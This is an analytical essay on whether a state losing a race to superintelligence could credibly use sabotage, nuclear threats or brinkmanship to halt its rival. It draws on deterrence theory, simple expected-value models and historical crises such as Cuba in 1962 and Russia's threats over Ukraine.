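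Deterrence takes more time than a strike, because a ruler has to issue a warning and give the rival time to absorb it and comply. A ruler who thinks he has only a few months may decide that a warning would just help the rival prepare. The leading state does best to make the race look as if it is still at the early stage. A trailing state that expects this deception has reason to act on suspicion.

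### The ladder from sabotage to nuclear use

A trailing state has other options to try before it considers nuclear weapons. The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal, by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes an escalation ladder that starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a rival's training run, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them. Conventional attacks on the same targets come after that, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these will probably be unnecessary. The top rung, "broader hostilities", includes threats against targets unrelated to AI.

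Delaney's ladder, unlike theirs, mentions nuclear weapons. He places tactical nuclear strikes (with smaller weapons meant for limited use) on AI infrastructure above conventional missile strikes. A high-altitude nuclear explosion, which would destroy electronics across much of the United States, is higher still. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one below it.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, give a reason why the lower rungs may not deter anyone. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting an AI project is about as bad for a state as having a rival sabotage it, since the state loses the project either way. In the earlier notation, H is then close to zero and the threshold G/(G+H) is close to 1, so the leading state should press on unless sabotage is nearly certain.

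The trailing state is therefore stuck with believable threats that do too little harm and very harmful threats that its rival may not believe.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival has to spend money and effort on protecting its project, which slows its research, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. This is a good defence of sabotage as a way to delay a rival, but sabotage still gives the rival little reason to stop voluntarily.

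Katzke and Futerman suggest limiting the strike as another way around the problem. They accept that full American nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as an American superintelligence. But an attacker might judge that a limited strike, with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, would lead only to a limited war, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. They note that Russian military planners have recently discussed limited nuclear strikes.

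This argument works better for conventional strikes than for nuclear ones. Suppose a conventional attack has a 0.5 chance of stopping the project, instead of 0.6, but r is only 0.2. The alarmed ruler values it at about 48, compared with 34 for the nuclear strike. He would choose nuclear weapons only if conventional ones couldn't stop the project, either because the data centres were too well protected or because his conventional missiles couldn't reach them. China's conventional missiles might not have the range. Its known intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads, so American officials who saw one coming could not safely assume that it was conventional.

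China would also have to break with its doctrine. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Katzke and Futerman observe that its recent nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on the promise, but a nuclear threat over AI would openly contradict it. Washington might doubt the threat because of this contradiction, or it might take the threat more seriously, since a government that drops a sixty-year-old policy presumably has a strong reason.

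Even actions short of a nuclear strike, such as sabotage, carry some nuclear risk. Wildeford and Delaney, in their essay on sabotage, note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese rulers might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Sabotage could also set off an escalation that neither government chose.

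### Whether the leading state would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with the nuclear standoff it was modelled on. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible and usually easy to trace, and the victim can be confident of hitting back. A dangerous advance in AI may have none of these properties. Hendrycks and Khoja object that this judges a plan for pre-emption by the standards of retaliation. A state that disables a project before it becomes dangerous doesn't need its weapons to survive a first strike or its rival to know who did it.

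Hendrycks and Khoja are right to dismiss these objections for sabotage, but the objections apply fully to a nuclear threat. Anonymous sabotage can't support a demand, because a threat only works if the target knows who is making it and what would satisfy them. A state that threatens nuclear use therefore has to give up anonymity. It also has to rely on weapons that survive until it uses them.

The best-known objection to Hendrycks and Khoja is that AI development has no clear red lines and so invites salami tactics. The two reply that states should treat an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, as a red line that justifies sabotage.

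David Abecassis, who wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's critique, worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. Even if they are right, full automation may arrive gradually. If AI does half of a company's research this year and four fifths of it next year, a rival will struggle to tell when the company passed the threshold.

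Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft that stray into NATO airspace. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO member shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no member ever would.

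These examples show that vague threats can deter dramatic acts, but they are less helpful for AI research, which companies do every day with their government's approval. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people see training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja think these norms will change as governments understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may well be right, but the trailing state needs the norms to change before the middle stage of the race ends.

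A trailing state that threatens to strike if its rival gets too close also needs to know how close the rival is. In his AI Frontiers essay, Jason Ross Arnold lists four obstacles to knowing this. Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, since better algorithms can matter as much. Progress may come in bursts that are over before anyone has analysed them. The work is spread over many laboratories. The spying needed to follow it can cause a crisis, especially since the same spies could steal the technology. As an example of a surprise, Arnold gives R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and that senior officials from two American administrations said they had not expected.

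Mistakes would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival is close to superintelligence, that the trailing state's spies would notice this 80% of the time, and that they raise a false alarm 10% of the time when the rival isn't close. A ruler who struck at every alarm would then be wrong about 70% of the time.

False alarms also weaken the assurance that the leading state will be safe if it complies. Arnold describes how each side could then come to suspect that the other will attack if it thinks a breakthrough is near, and so be tempted to attack first.

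Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would be dangerous even if no one had proposed MAIM. They expect inspections and regular talks, backed by the threat of sabotage, to reduce the uncertainty. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that the threats would be less reliable until governments had agreed on such measures, and a trailing state might need to make its threat before then.

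The trailing state's weapons might also hit the right buildings and still not stop the project. Wildeford and Delaney note that a company can rebuild data centres or spread a training run over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI currently needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment in buildings that are hard to hide or put underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. So dispersal is mostly a problem for threats made some years from now.

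Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If the attacks cause that delay, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, and they cover every kind of attack from hacking to nuclear strikes. Since he thinks nuclear strikes are far less likely than cyberattacks, his estimate of the chance that China makes a nuclear threat and the United States obeys it would have to be much lower.

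Delaney thinks the United States might not back down, partly because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. A state with that reputation would find it hard to convince anyone with words alone. Delaney suggests that it could show it was serious by escalating one step at a time. This seems plausible, but the rival would also learn from each step which of its own facilities it needs to protect.

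Russia may be more worrying than China. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason to attack, since China can still hope to catch up. Russia also has a nuclear arsenal about as large as America's.

### Making a strike pointless

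The leading state can reduce the danger by raising r or by lowering s. Wildeford and Delaney describe the first option, in which the United States would commit itself in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI. The alarmed ruler decides against striking once r passes 0.72, so the commitment wouldn't have to be perfect. But, as with other such commitments, a president would have good reason not to start a nuclear war if the attack had destroyed data centres but left cities intact.

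*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes lowering s instead. The name comes from nuclear strategy, in which a force that can "ride out" an attack does not have to fire at the first warning. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and doesn't require the United States to win the race or slow it down.

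The amount of resilience needed depends on r. If r is 0.5, the alarmed ruler stops wanting to strike when s falls below about 0.23. If r is 0.7, he stops when s falls below about 0.55. Even modest resilience could therefore remove the temptation to strike a rival that would very probably retaliate. Resilience also has an advantage over a threat of retaliation, because the leading state doesn't have to convince anybody that it would do something terrible.

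However, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of heavily fortified data centres could make rivals think a state was bidding for dominance. Suppose a ruler with an L of 40 sees an s of 0.6. He values a strike at 38, so he holds back. The leading state then hardens its data centres, which halves s to 0.3 but alarms him so much that L drops to 19. A strike is now worth about 22 to him, more than losing. Hardening would also take years, and he might prefer to strike before it was finished.

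Resilience would be less provocative if it protected power grids and hospitals as well as AI laboratories, and if both sides had it. A trailing state that could withstand its rival's AI-enabled weapons would have less to fear from losing, so its own L would rise. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes a related case, treating MAIM as a system of preventive-war threats and offering mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative.

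### Studies and games about preventive attack

No state has yet lost a race to superintelligence, so researchers have to rely on analysis and role-play. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios in which a state might use force to gain or deny the benefits of artificial general intelligence. They judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and find that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to keep a monopoly on such AI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

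*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND version of the study, uses four variables, quoted in the newsletter Import AI: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, how much it would harm the attacker, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway. The second roughly matches s, the third roughly matches r, and the other two bear on L. According to the paper, an attack is most likely if rulers expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, with a lasting benefit to whoever is first.

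The finding about monopolies counts against the credibility of the trailing state's threat. A state that already has advanced AI knows that the technology works and may have new, easier ways to attack, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a prediction and attack a nuclear power with older weapons. Burdette and Demelash reason from cases and principles and attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so "low" could mean several probabilities.

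Import AI draws the lesson from the study that if belief in very powerful AI makes preventive attacks more likely, people who explain its power to governments may be increasing the danger. The same belief would also make a trailing state's threats more credible, since a ruler who has just learned what he might lose has a lower L.

Some experts have behaved in line with this in role-playing exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one set of exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to an apparent breakthrough in artificial general intelligence. Those who thought that the first state to get it would have a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their advice depended heavily on how much time they thought they had.

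Other evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams usually play technology companies and the governments of countries such as China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the front-runner from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers, who drew their conclusions from 43 games over four years, say that this concern has grown. They also found that disrupting chip supplies slowed AI progress without stopping it, which suggests that players who attack should not expect a high success rate.

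The games show that intelligent people can talk themselves into an attack in an afternoon, but they are weak evidence about how often a real ruler would do so. Players know that they won't suffer the consequences, and someone who has come to explore dramatic futures may want to see one. "Military action" also covers much more than nuclear strikes.

### The record of nuclear coercion

The historical record has more cases than the games, though none involves AI. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) uses a dataset of more than 200 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001, each backed by the possibility of force. Threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for states without them. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons are poor tools of compellence because the coercer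 usually can't use them to seize what it wants, and using them as punishment would have severe consequences for the coercer itself.

A trailing state in an AI race has both problems. It can't capture a superintelligence by bombing the data centre, and punishing its rival with a nuclear strike would invite a nuclear reply. The percentages need careful interpretation, though, because the dataset includes threats by nuclear states even when nobody mentioned nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers may make harder demands than other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann try to correct for these selection effects and still find no advantage for nuclear states.

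Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He looked only at crises between nuclear powers, counting 20 from 1945 to 2001, and asked whether each state achieved its main goals. States with more warheads than their opponent succeeded in 14 of 26 cases (54%), compared with 4 of 26 (15%) for states with fewer. He argues that a state with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war and so can tolerate a higher risk of one.

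Kroenig's sample is small, and its 52 cases are 26 pairs of states, each counted once from each side. The United States accounts for many of the successes, and it often had other advantages, such as stronger conventional forces or more at stake. His result might therefore show that powerful states tend to win crises whether or not they have more warheads.

For a trailing state, though, the disagreement matters less than it seems to. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, China's nuclear weapons would add little to a demand that the United States halt its AI. If Kroenig is right, China would usually lose, because its arsenal is growing quickly but is still much smaller than America's. Russia, whose arsenal is much larger than China's, would do somewhat better on Kroenig's account.

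Very few of the states in either dataset faced anything like the end of the regime if they backed down, so most of the rulers had a fairly high L. The data show that rulers with something left to lose rarely get much from nuclear threats, as the strike calculation would suggest, but they provide less evidence about a ruler who thinks he is finished.

#### Two plans to attack China's nuclear programme

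The closest precedent for attacking a rival's project before it is complete is the American debate about whether to attack China's nuclear program before its first weapons were ready. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed this debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy took the idea of an attack seriously. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, tried to find out whether the Soviet Union would join an attack on the Chinese facilities or at least tolerate one. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also discussed sabotage by commandos from Taiwan.

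Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against an attack. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the balance of power only slightly, and thought air strikes might miss some facilities and would at best delay the programme by a few years. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, preferring to let China carry out its test. China exploded its first bomb the following month.

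At that time China could not retaliate against American cities, so the risk of ruin was much lower than it would be in an attack on a nuclear power today. Washington still did not attack, because it could tolerate a Chinese bomb. If it had valued that outcome at 80, with s at 0.5 and r at only 0.1, an attack would have been worth 81. A gain that small would not have justified the political damage. The case shows that even a very worried government can decide that a rival's new weapon is tolerable. It doesn't rule out a preventive attack by a state that expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy it, because that state would value waiting much less.

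Five years later the Soviet Union was considering an attack. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, Soviet officials hinted that they might strike China's nuclear facilities, and one of them asked an American diplomat how Washington would react. In October, China moved its top officials out of Beijing and resumed border talks. Nuclear coercion seems to have worked in this case, but the Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons than China and was only asking for talks. A trailing state that demanded an end to its rival's AI project would be asking for much more from a much weaker position.

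#### Russian threats over Ukraine

The most recent large test is Russia's war in Ukraine. When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion in February 2022, he warned any country that interfered of consequences greater than any in its history. In September, after Ukraine had retaken a large area in the north-east, he said that Russia would use every means available to defend its territory and that this was "not a bluff". Nine days later he declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia. The next day Ukraine retook Lyman, a town in one of those regions, and in November it retook the city of Kherson in another, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

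American officials nevertheless took the danger very seriously. According to Adam Entous's *The Partnership* (The New York Times, 2025), intelligence agencies had put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 5 to 10%. They then overheard General Sergei Surovikin, who commanded the Russian forces in Ukraine, talking about using tactical nuclear weapons to stop the Ukrainians from crossing the Dnipro river and heading for Crimea. After that, the agencies put the chance at 50% if the Russian lines in the south collapsed.

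Russia's lines did not collapse, and its troops withdrew across the Dnipro in fairly good order, so nobody learned whether the estimate was right. The United States had meanwhile warned Russia of "catastrophic consequences" if it used nuclear weapons, and President Xi had publicly opposed using or threatening to use them. Either might have influenced Putin, as might the doubtful military value of a small nuclear strike against dispersed troops.

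Russia's nuclear threats seem to have worked as deterrence but mostly failed as compellence. NATO countries did not send combat troops or enforce a no-fly zone, although they had other reasons to stay out of the war. They kept arming Ukraine and eventually supplied tanks, F-16 fighters and long-range missiles they had at first refused to send. The threats probably delayed some of these deliveries by months. In August 2024 Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region, and Russia again responded with conventional weapons.

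A threat that made the leading state in an AI race hesitate for half a year could give a state that is a few months behind time to catch up, even if the leading state never formally conceded anything. But Western governments could delay a missile shipment quietly and with little harm to themselves, whereas a company that paused its most advanced AI project for six months would lose ground to its domestic competitors as well as to the state making the threat.

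The 50% estimate is the best available evidence that a nuclear power's intelligence agencies can believe a rival would use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. The agencies based it on what a Russian general said when he didn't expect Americans to hear, and on seeing a Russian army in danger of collapse. Russia had been making public threats for months by then, but the estimate had stayed at 10% or below. A state losing an AI race might never have a front line that could visibly collapse.

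The target was also different, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and the United States had not promised a nuclear response on its behalf. Russian planners could therefore hope to keep r fairly low. But a strike on American data centres would kill Americans on American soil. A ruler who would risk a strike on Ukraine with an L of 20 might need an L close to 0 to risk one on the United States.

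## Threats that leave something to chance

A leader who would never order a nuclear strike might still send warships into a crowded strait or put missile crews on alert, and either step could lead to nuclear war. Brinkmanship relies on such steps. Schelling thought this got around the credibility problem because a state only has to threaten to make war more likely, not to start one.

Thomas Schelling compared the two sides to climbers roped together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the jumper would die too. But the edge slopes down gradually, so either climber can move to where he might slip despite trying not to, and drag the other down with him. The climber who finds the danger harder to bear gives in.

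Saying "I may act" normally weakens a threat, because it shows that the threatener still has a choice, and his rival can guess what he will choose. Schelling made an exception for cases in which the threatener himself can't be sure whether he will act. To make this kind of threat, a government has to do something that leaves everyone, itself included, less sure that it will keep control. It can't just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

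Leaders can lose control of a crisis in several ways. Crews on high alert get tired and make mistakes. Radars give false warnings, which officers believe more readily when they already expect an attack. A commander with delegated authority may fire when the president would not. Ships and aircraft collide or shoot at each other, and a local clash escalates. Even an orderly government may decide differently depending on which officials are present and which studies are finished.

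This kind of threat also does less harm if it fails. If a state exposes both sides to a one in twenty chance of nuclear war and its rival does not back down, both still have a nineteen in twenty chance of avoiding war.

A threat that leaves something to chance also suits compellence, because the danger can start at once and continue until the rival complies. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that might set off a war on any given day, and that nobody can stop until the rival meets the demand. The daily risk has to be small, because otherwise the war may come before the rival has had time to comply.

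### How much risk each side will accept

Let V be the value of prevailing, Y the value of yielding and Z the value of disaster. A ruler who holds on at a risk r of disaster, and who is sure to prevail if disaster doesn't happen, can expect (1 − r)V + rZ. He does better to hold on as long as this is more than Y. The highest risk he will accept, his critical risk, is therefore

(V − Y)/(V − Z).

If prevailing is worth 100 and disaster 0, the highest risk of disaster a ruler will accept is 1 − Y/100, where Y is the value he places on yielding. For the trailing state's ruler, yielding means losing the race, so Y equals L, the value he places on losing. The alarmed ruler, whose L is 19, accepts a risk of up to 81%. If yielding would leave the leading state's president with shared control of advanced AI, and he values that at 70, he accepts a risk of only up to 30%.

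The alarmed ruler's 81% is also his estimate of the chance that losing the race would destroy his regime (0.9 × 0.9). He will accept any smaller chance of nuclear war to avoid losing. The sceptic, who puts the chance of destruction at 20%, will accept a risk of war of up to 20%, although he would not order a strike at the odds in the previous section. So even a moderately worried ruler can make this kind of threat believable.

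Critical risk is a ratio, so it can be compared between two states without deciding whether one values its survival more than the other. At any risk between 30% and 81%, the president would rather yield and the alarmed ruler would rather hold on, which seems to favour the trailing state. Powell (2003) uses the same ratio to measure resolve in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*. He concludes, much as Fearon does about North Korea, that small nuclear states can generally deter the United States from overthrowing their regimes.

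A ruler who thinks national ruin is worse than the end of his regime will accept less risk. If the alarmed ruler values disaster at −100, the highest risk he will accept falls to about 41%. A president who gives disaster the same value will accept at most 15%, so the gap between the two remains.

The gap nearly disappears if the leading state's president also thinks that losing would be catastrophic. He might fear that his rival would secretly continue during a halt and finish first. If he values yielding at 25, he accepts a risk of 75%, and both sides are then willing to accept a high risk. The trailing state can avoid this by asking for less, such as inspections. If the president values accepting inspections at 90, he accepts a risk of only 10%.

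### When neither side knows the other's limit

If each side knew how much risk the other would accept, there would be no crisis. The side with the lower limit would know its rival could outlast it, and would yield before running any risk. Powell argues that crises happen only when each side thinks it might be the more resolved.

In his model, the risk of disaster rises for as long as the crisis lasts, and each state decides how high to let it go before quitting. The state that holds out longer wins, but by then both have run the risk at which the loser quit. Fearon's comparison of nuclear crises to auctions therefore fits only an auction in which both bidders pay the loser's bid.

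States in such an auction should bid well below their limits. Powell gives an example in which each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's critical risk is 10% or less. A state whose own limit is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It would accept a 10% risk if that made victory certain, but holding on a little longer only makes victory slightly more likely.

The 81% and 30% are thus upper limits rather than forecasts, and the side with the higher limit can still lose. In Powell's model, a state gives up sooner if it believes its adversary is tough, so an alarmed ruler who mistakes a hesitant president for a determined one may give up first.

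Uncertainty also gives the leading state a reason to test its rival. Suppose a sceptical ruler would give up once the risk reached 3%. A president who values yielding at 70 should hold out until then if he sees even an 8% chance that he is facing a sceptic. The public evidence makes China's rulers look more sceptical than alarmed, so an American president would probably hold out. A ruler in Beijing who really was alarmed would then have to run some risk to show it.

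Both sides can also go further than either intended. Suppose each round of a crisis carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each side always believes that one more round will make the other yield. Each decision looks reasonable because 10% is well below the maximum risk either side would accept. After five rounds, however, the cumulative risk is about 41%.

### A race that continues during the crisis

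In an AI race, the leading state can keep developing its AI during a crisis, and may soon no longer need to fear its rival. The calculation so far leaves this out because it treats the trailing state's demand as a single dispute over a fixed prize.

Suppose the leading state needs 26 more weeks to build a superintelligence that would protect it, and the trailing state has created a 1% weekly risk of nuclear war. The chance of getting through all 26 weeks is about 77%, so holding out is worth 77 to the president, more than the 70 he gets by yielding. At 2% a week, the chance falls to about 59% and he should yield. If the leading state is only ten weeks from finishing, the weekly risk has to be above 3.5% before he should yield. A trailing state that waits therefore has to create a higher weekly risk, and it has less time to do so.

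Powell's model leaves this out, because its states care about risk but not about time. Powell cites Barry Nalebuff's result that making each day of a crisis more dangerous doesn't raise the total risk the two sides run, because they quit sooner. This result is unlikely to hold when one side gains by stalling.

The trailing state's ability to renew its threat can also make its rival more stubborn. If the prospect of further demands lowers the value of yielding from 70 to 50, the president's critical risk rises from 30% to 50%.

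### Who decides to launch

Pauly and McDermott think the standard theory of brinkmanship overlooks the fact that after nearly any accident, a person still has to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A collision between two aircraft doesn't launch a missile, and even an accidental nuclear explosion doesn't become a nuclear war unless somebody responds. If launching would be irrational before the accident, it is normally still irrational afterwards. They replace Schelling's image of a slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge, perhaps injured but still able to choose whether to go further down.

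"The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship" identifies three ways chance can enter a crisis. An accident can force a ruler to make a decision at a bad moment. The ruler can lose control of himself through panic, anger or a mistaken belief that an attack has begun. Or he can lose control of others, such as an officer with authority to fire or an enemy who reacts more violently than the ruler expected. The ruler still makes the choice in the first two cases, and another person makes it in the third.

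So the uncertainty, in their view, comes largely from how people behave under stress. They cite experiments in which angry people took more risks and were more confident of winning, while frightened people were more cautious. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the Soviet ambassador told Henry Kissinger that people in Moscow had become so angry that they wanted to send troops. He may have been exaggerating for effect, but a threat like this works only if the listener thinks anger can override calculation. (Faking madness is a different strategy, with problems of its own.)

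If these findings apply to rulers, dread of a rival's superintelligence might make a ruler cautious, but deaths or a public humiliation would be more likely to make him reckless.

Three scholars replied in a roundtable, *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023). Marika Landau-Wells points out that a risk of mechanical failure that exists with or without the threat gives the threatener no leverage. She finds it reassuring that accidents leave people a choice, but thinks emotions add new routes to war.

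Joshua Rovner doubts that such threats work. Rulers tend to assume that their adversaries are more united and disciplined than they are, so they may not believe an adversary could lose control. A vague threat may also look like a lack of resolve. He notes that nobody has started a nuclear war in eight decades, despite many opportunities, and suggests that these threats may neither coerce anyone nor cause much danger.

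His point about discipline is good and applies to an AI race. American officials who think of the Chinese state as tightly controlled may read a rash act by a local commander as a deliberate order from Beijing. His argument from history is weaker. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would still have been 45%.

Janice Gross Stein applied the theory to Ukraine. She thinks the war was not a fair test, at least in its first year or so, because Russia made veiled threats without putting its strategic forces on alert or taking tactical weapons out of storage. The United States increased its aid step by step and watched how Russia reacted. She warns that this method can lead to false conclusions, since no one knows where the limit is until someone crosses it. Pauly and McDermott replied to Rovner that the net effect of brinkmanship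 is "as yet unclear".

#### Whether wars start by accident

The historian Marc Trachtenberg had already questioned whether great wars start inadvertently. As Hymans and colleagues recount, his article *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990/91) argued that the idea rests to an extraordinary degree on one episode, the July 1914 crisis. Trachtenberg found very little evidence for the usual story that military timetables overwhelmed the statesmen. He thought the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, stopped trying to keep the peace and chose to let events take their course. Other scholars contest his reading, and Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen debated it with him in 1991.

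Even if Trachtenberg is right, brinkmanship could still work. A chancellor who gives up on avoiding war after weeks of strain is dangerous to his rivals, whether or not anyone calls the war an accident. For the threat to work, its target only has to believe that events could get out of hand. Trachtenberg himself found this belief in Washington during the Cuban missile crisis.

### Cuba, October 1962

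In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. The blockade couldn't remove missiles already on the island, but it put American and Soviet ships where they might fire on each other. The United States also put its nuclear bombers on the highest alert in their history.

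In a 1985 article that Powell quotes, Trachtenberg concluded that leading American officials thought nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side. They accepted some risk of war and deliberately used that risk to pressure the Soviets, but he didn't find them eager to raise it. Powell thinks this fits his model, in which states hate running the risk but hate backing down more.

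On 27 October, the worst day of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and when Kennedy heard, he reportedly remarked that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. The American fighters that took off to protect the plane carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedures required it.

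The US Navy dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the exhausted captain thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo before others calmed him down. Other veterans dispute his account. The next morning, operators of an American radar mistakenly reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida because someone had been running a test tape, as Scott Sagan describes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

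None of these events led automatically to war. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured attacking an anti-aircraft site if it shot down an American plane, but when a plane was shot down, Kennedy decided to wait. This supports Pauly and McDermott, since the outcome depended on the self-control of particular people, and one of them nearly lost it if Orlov's account is accurate.

The submarine was perhaps the most dangerous part of the crisis, but it gave Moscow no leverage because Washington didn't know about the torpedo. Both governments did know about the loss of the U-2 over Cuba, which showed them that the two leaders might not be able to hold their positions safely for much longer. A trailing state likewise gains no leverage from dangers that only its own officers know about.

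On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. It's hard to say how much the fear of losing control contributed, because he also had reason to expect a deliberate American attack on Cuba, where the United States had far stronger conventional forces. The night before, the president's brother had told the Soviet ambassador that the Americans would remove the missiles if the Soviets did not.

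According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the chance that the Soviets would have gone to war at between one in three and even. If he did accept a one in three risk of disaster, the formula implies that he valued yielding at no more than 67. But he gave this estimate after the crisis had ended well, so it is poor evidence of the risk he would have accepted at the time.

Kennedy also gave Khrushchev something in return, publicly promising not to invade Cuba and privately promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. Such concessions lower the other side's critical risk by making it less bad to yield. If the leading state in an AI race offered guarantees that raised the alarmed ruler's L from 19 to 60, his critical risk would fall from 81% to 40%. That would probably do more to get him to yield than the leading state trying to look tougher than he is.

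### From a damaged data centre to a nuclear alert

An AI-race crisis would probably start lower on the ladder of escalation, with sabotage. In one imagined case, hackers working for the trailing state damage the cooling system of the leading state's largest AI data centre to delay a training run by several months. But the malware spreads to the regional power grid, and people die when a hospital loses electricity. The trailing state has done much more harm than it planned, and the leading state can't tell that this was a mistake. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026 might help if the trailing state were willing to admit what it had done.

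A losing state that attacks the leading state has to admit the attack if it wants to make a demand. Suppose it does, and tells the leading state to halt its AI project. The leading state's president might privately have accepted a halt, but he now faces a furious public. Pauly and McDermott recall that after the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour in 1898, President McKinley wanted a peaceful settlement with Spain but could not hold back an angry Congress. Public anger can take the decision away from a president even when he has complete control of his forces.

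The leading state's ruler orders a cyberattack on the trailing state's data centres and on the military networks behind the sabotage. His planners don't know that one of these networks also carries orders to nuclear forces. Officers in the trailing state see their links to the missile units fail. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) describes this danger in conventional war, where an attack on ordinary military targets may also weaken an enemy's nuclear forces and make him think he is about to lose them. The danger would be greater in an AI race. The trailing state's ruler has heard for months that his rival's AI might disable his deterrent, so he could easily mistake a failed network for the start of a disarming attack. Events are most likely to get out of control at this point, and the Cuban crisis offers little guidance because neither ruler in 1962 feared that software could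 disarm him.

The losing state's ruler does not want to use nuclear weapons, so he sends his navy to stop ships carrying AI chips to the leading state. The leading state sends warships to escort them. A captain mistakes a drone for an incoming missile and opens fire, and sailors die on both sides. The clash can still stay small, but only if both rulers hold back. Pauly and McDermott cite Fiona Cunningham's finding that China has used conventional missiles, cyberattacks and space weapons to leave the adversary with the last chance to avoid nuclear escalation. They add that China has followed a more cautious policy since 2014.

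The trailing state then puts its nuclear forces on alert, moving mobile launchers out of their bases and sending submarines to sea. These are sensible precautions for a state that fears a first strike, but a state preparing to launch one would do the same, so the leading state raises its own alert. Schelling illustrated the danger with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same. A false radar warning that would have been harmless a month earlier might now give a ruler only minutes to decide whether to launch. If he has authorised his commanders to fire should he be killed, a broken link to the capital could leave the decision to them, and an automatic launch system would remove human decision altogether.

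Pauly and McDermott recommend hotlines, longer procedures for checking orders, and an end to launch-on-warning plans. These measures would make every step safer and so reduce the danger that gives the trailing state its leverage. A state that relies on brinkmanship therefore has a reason to refuse them.

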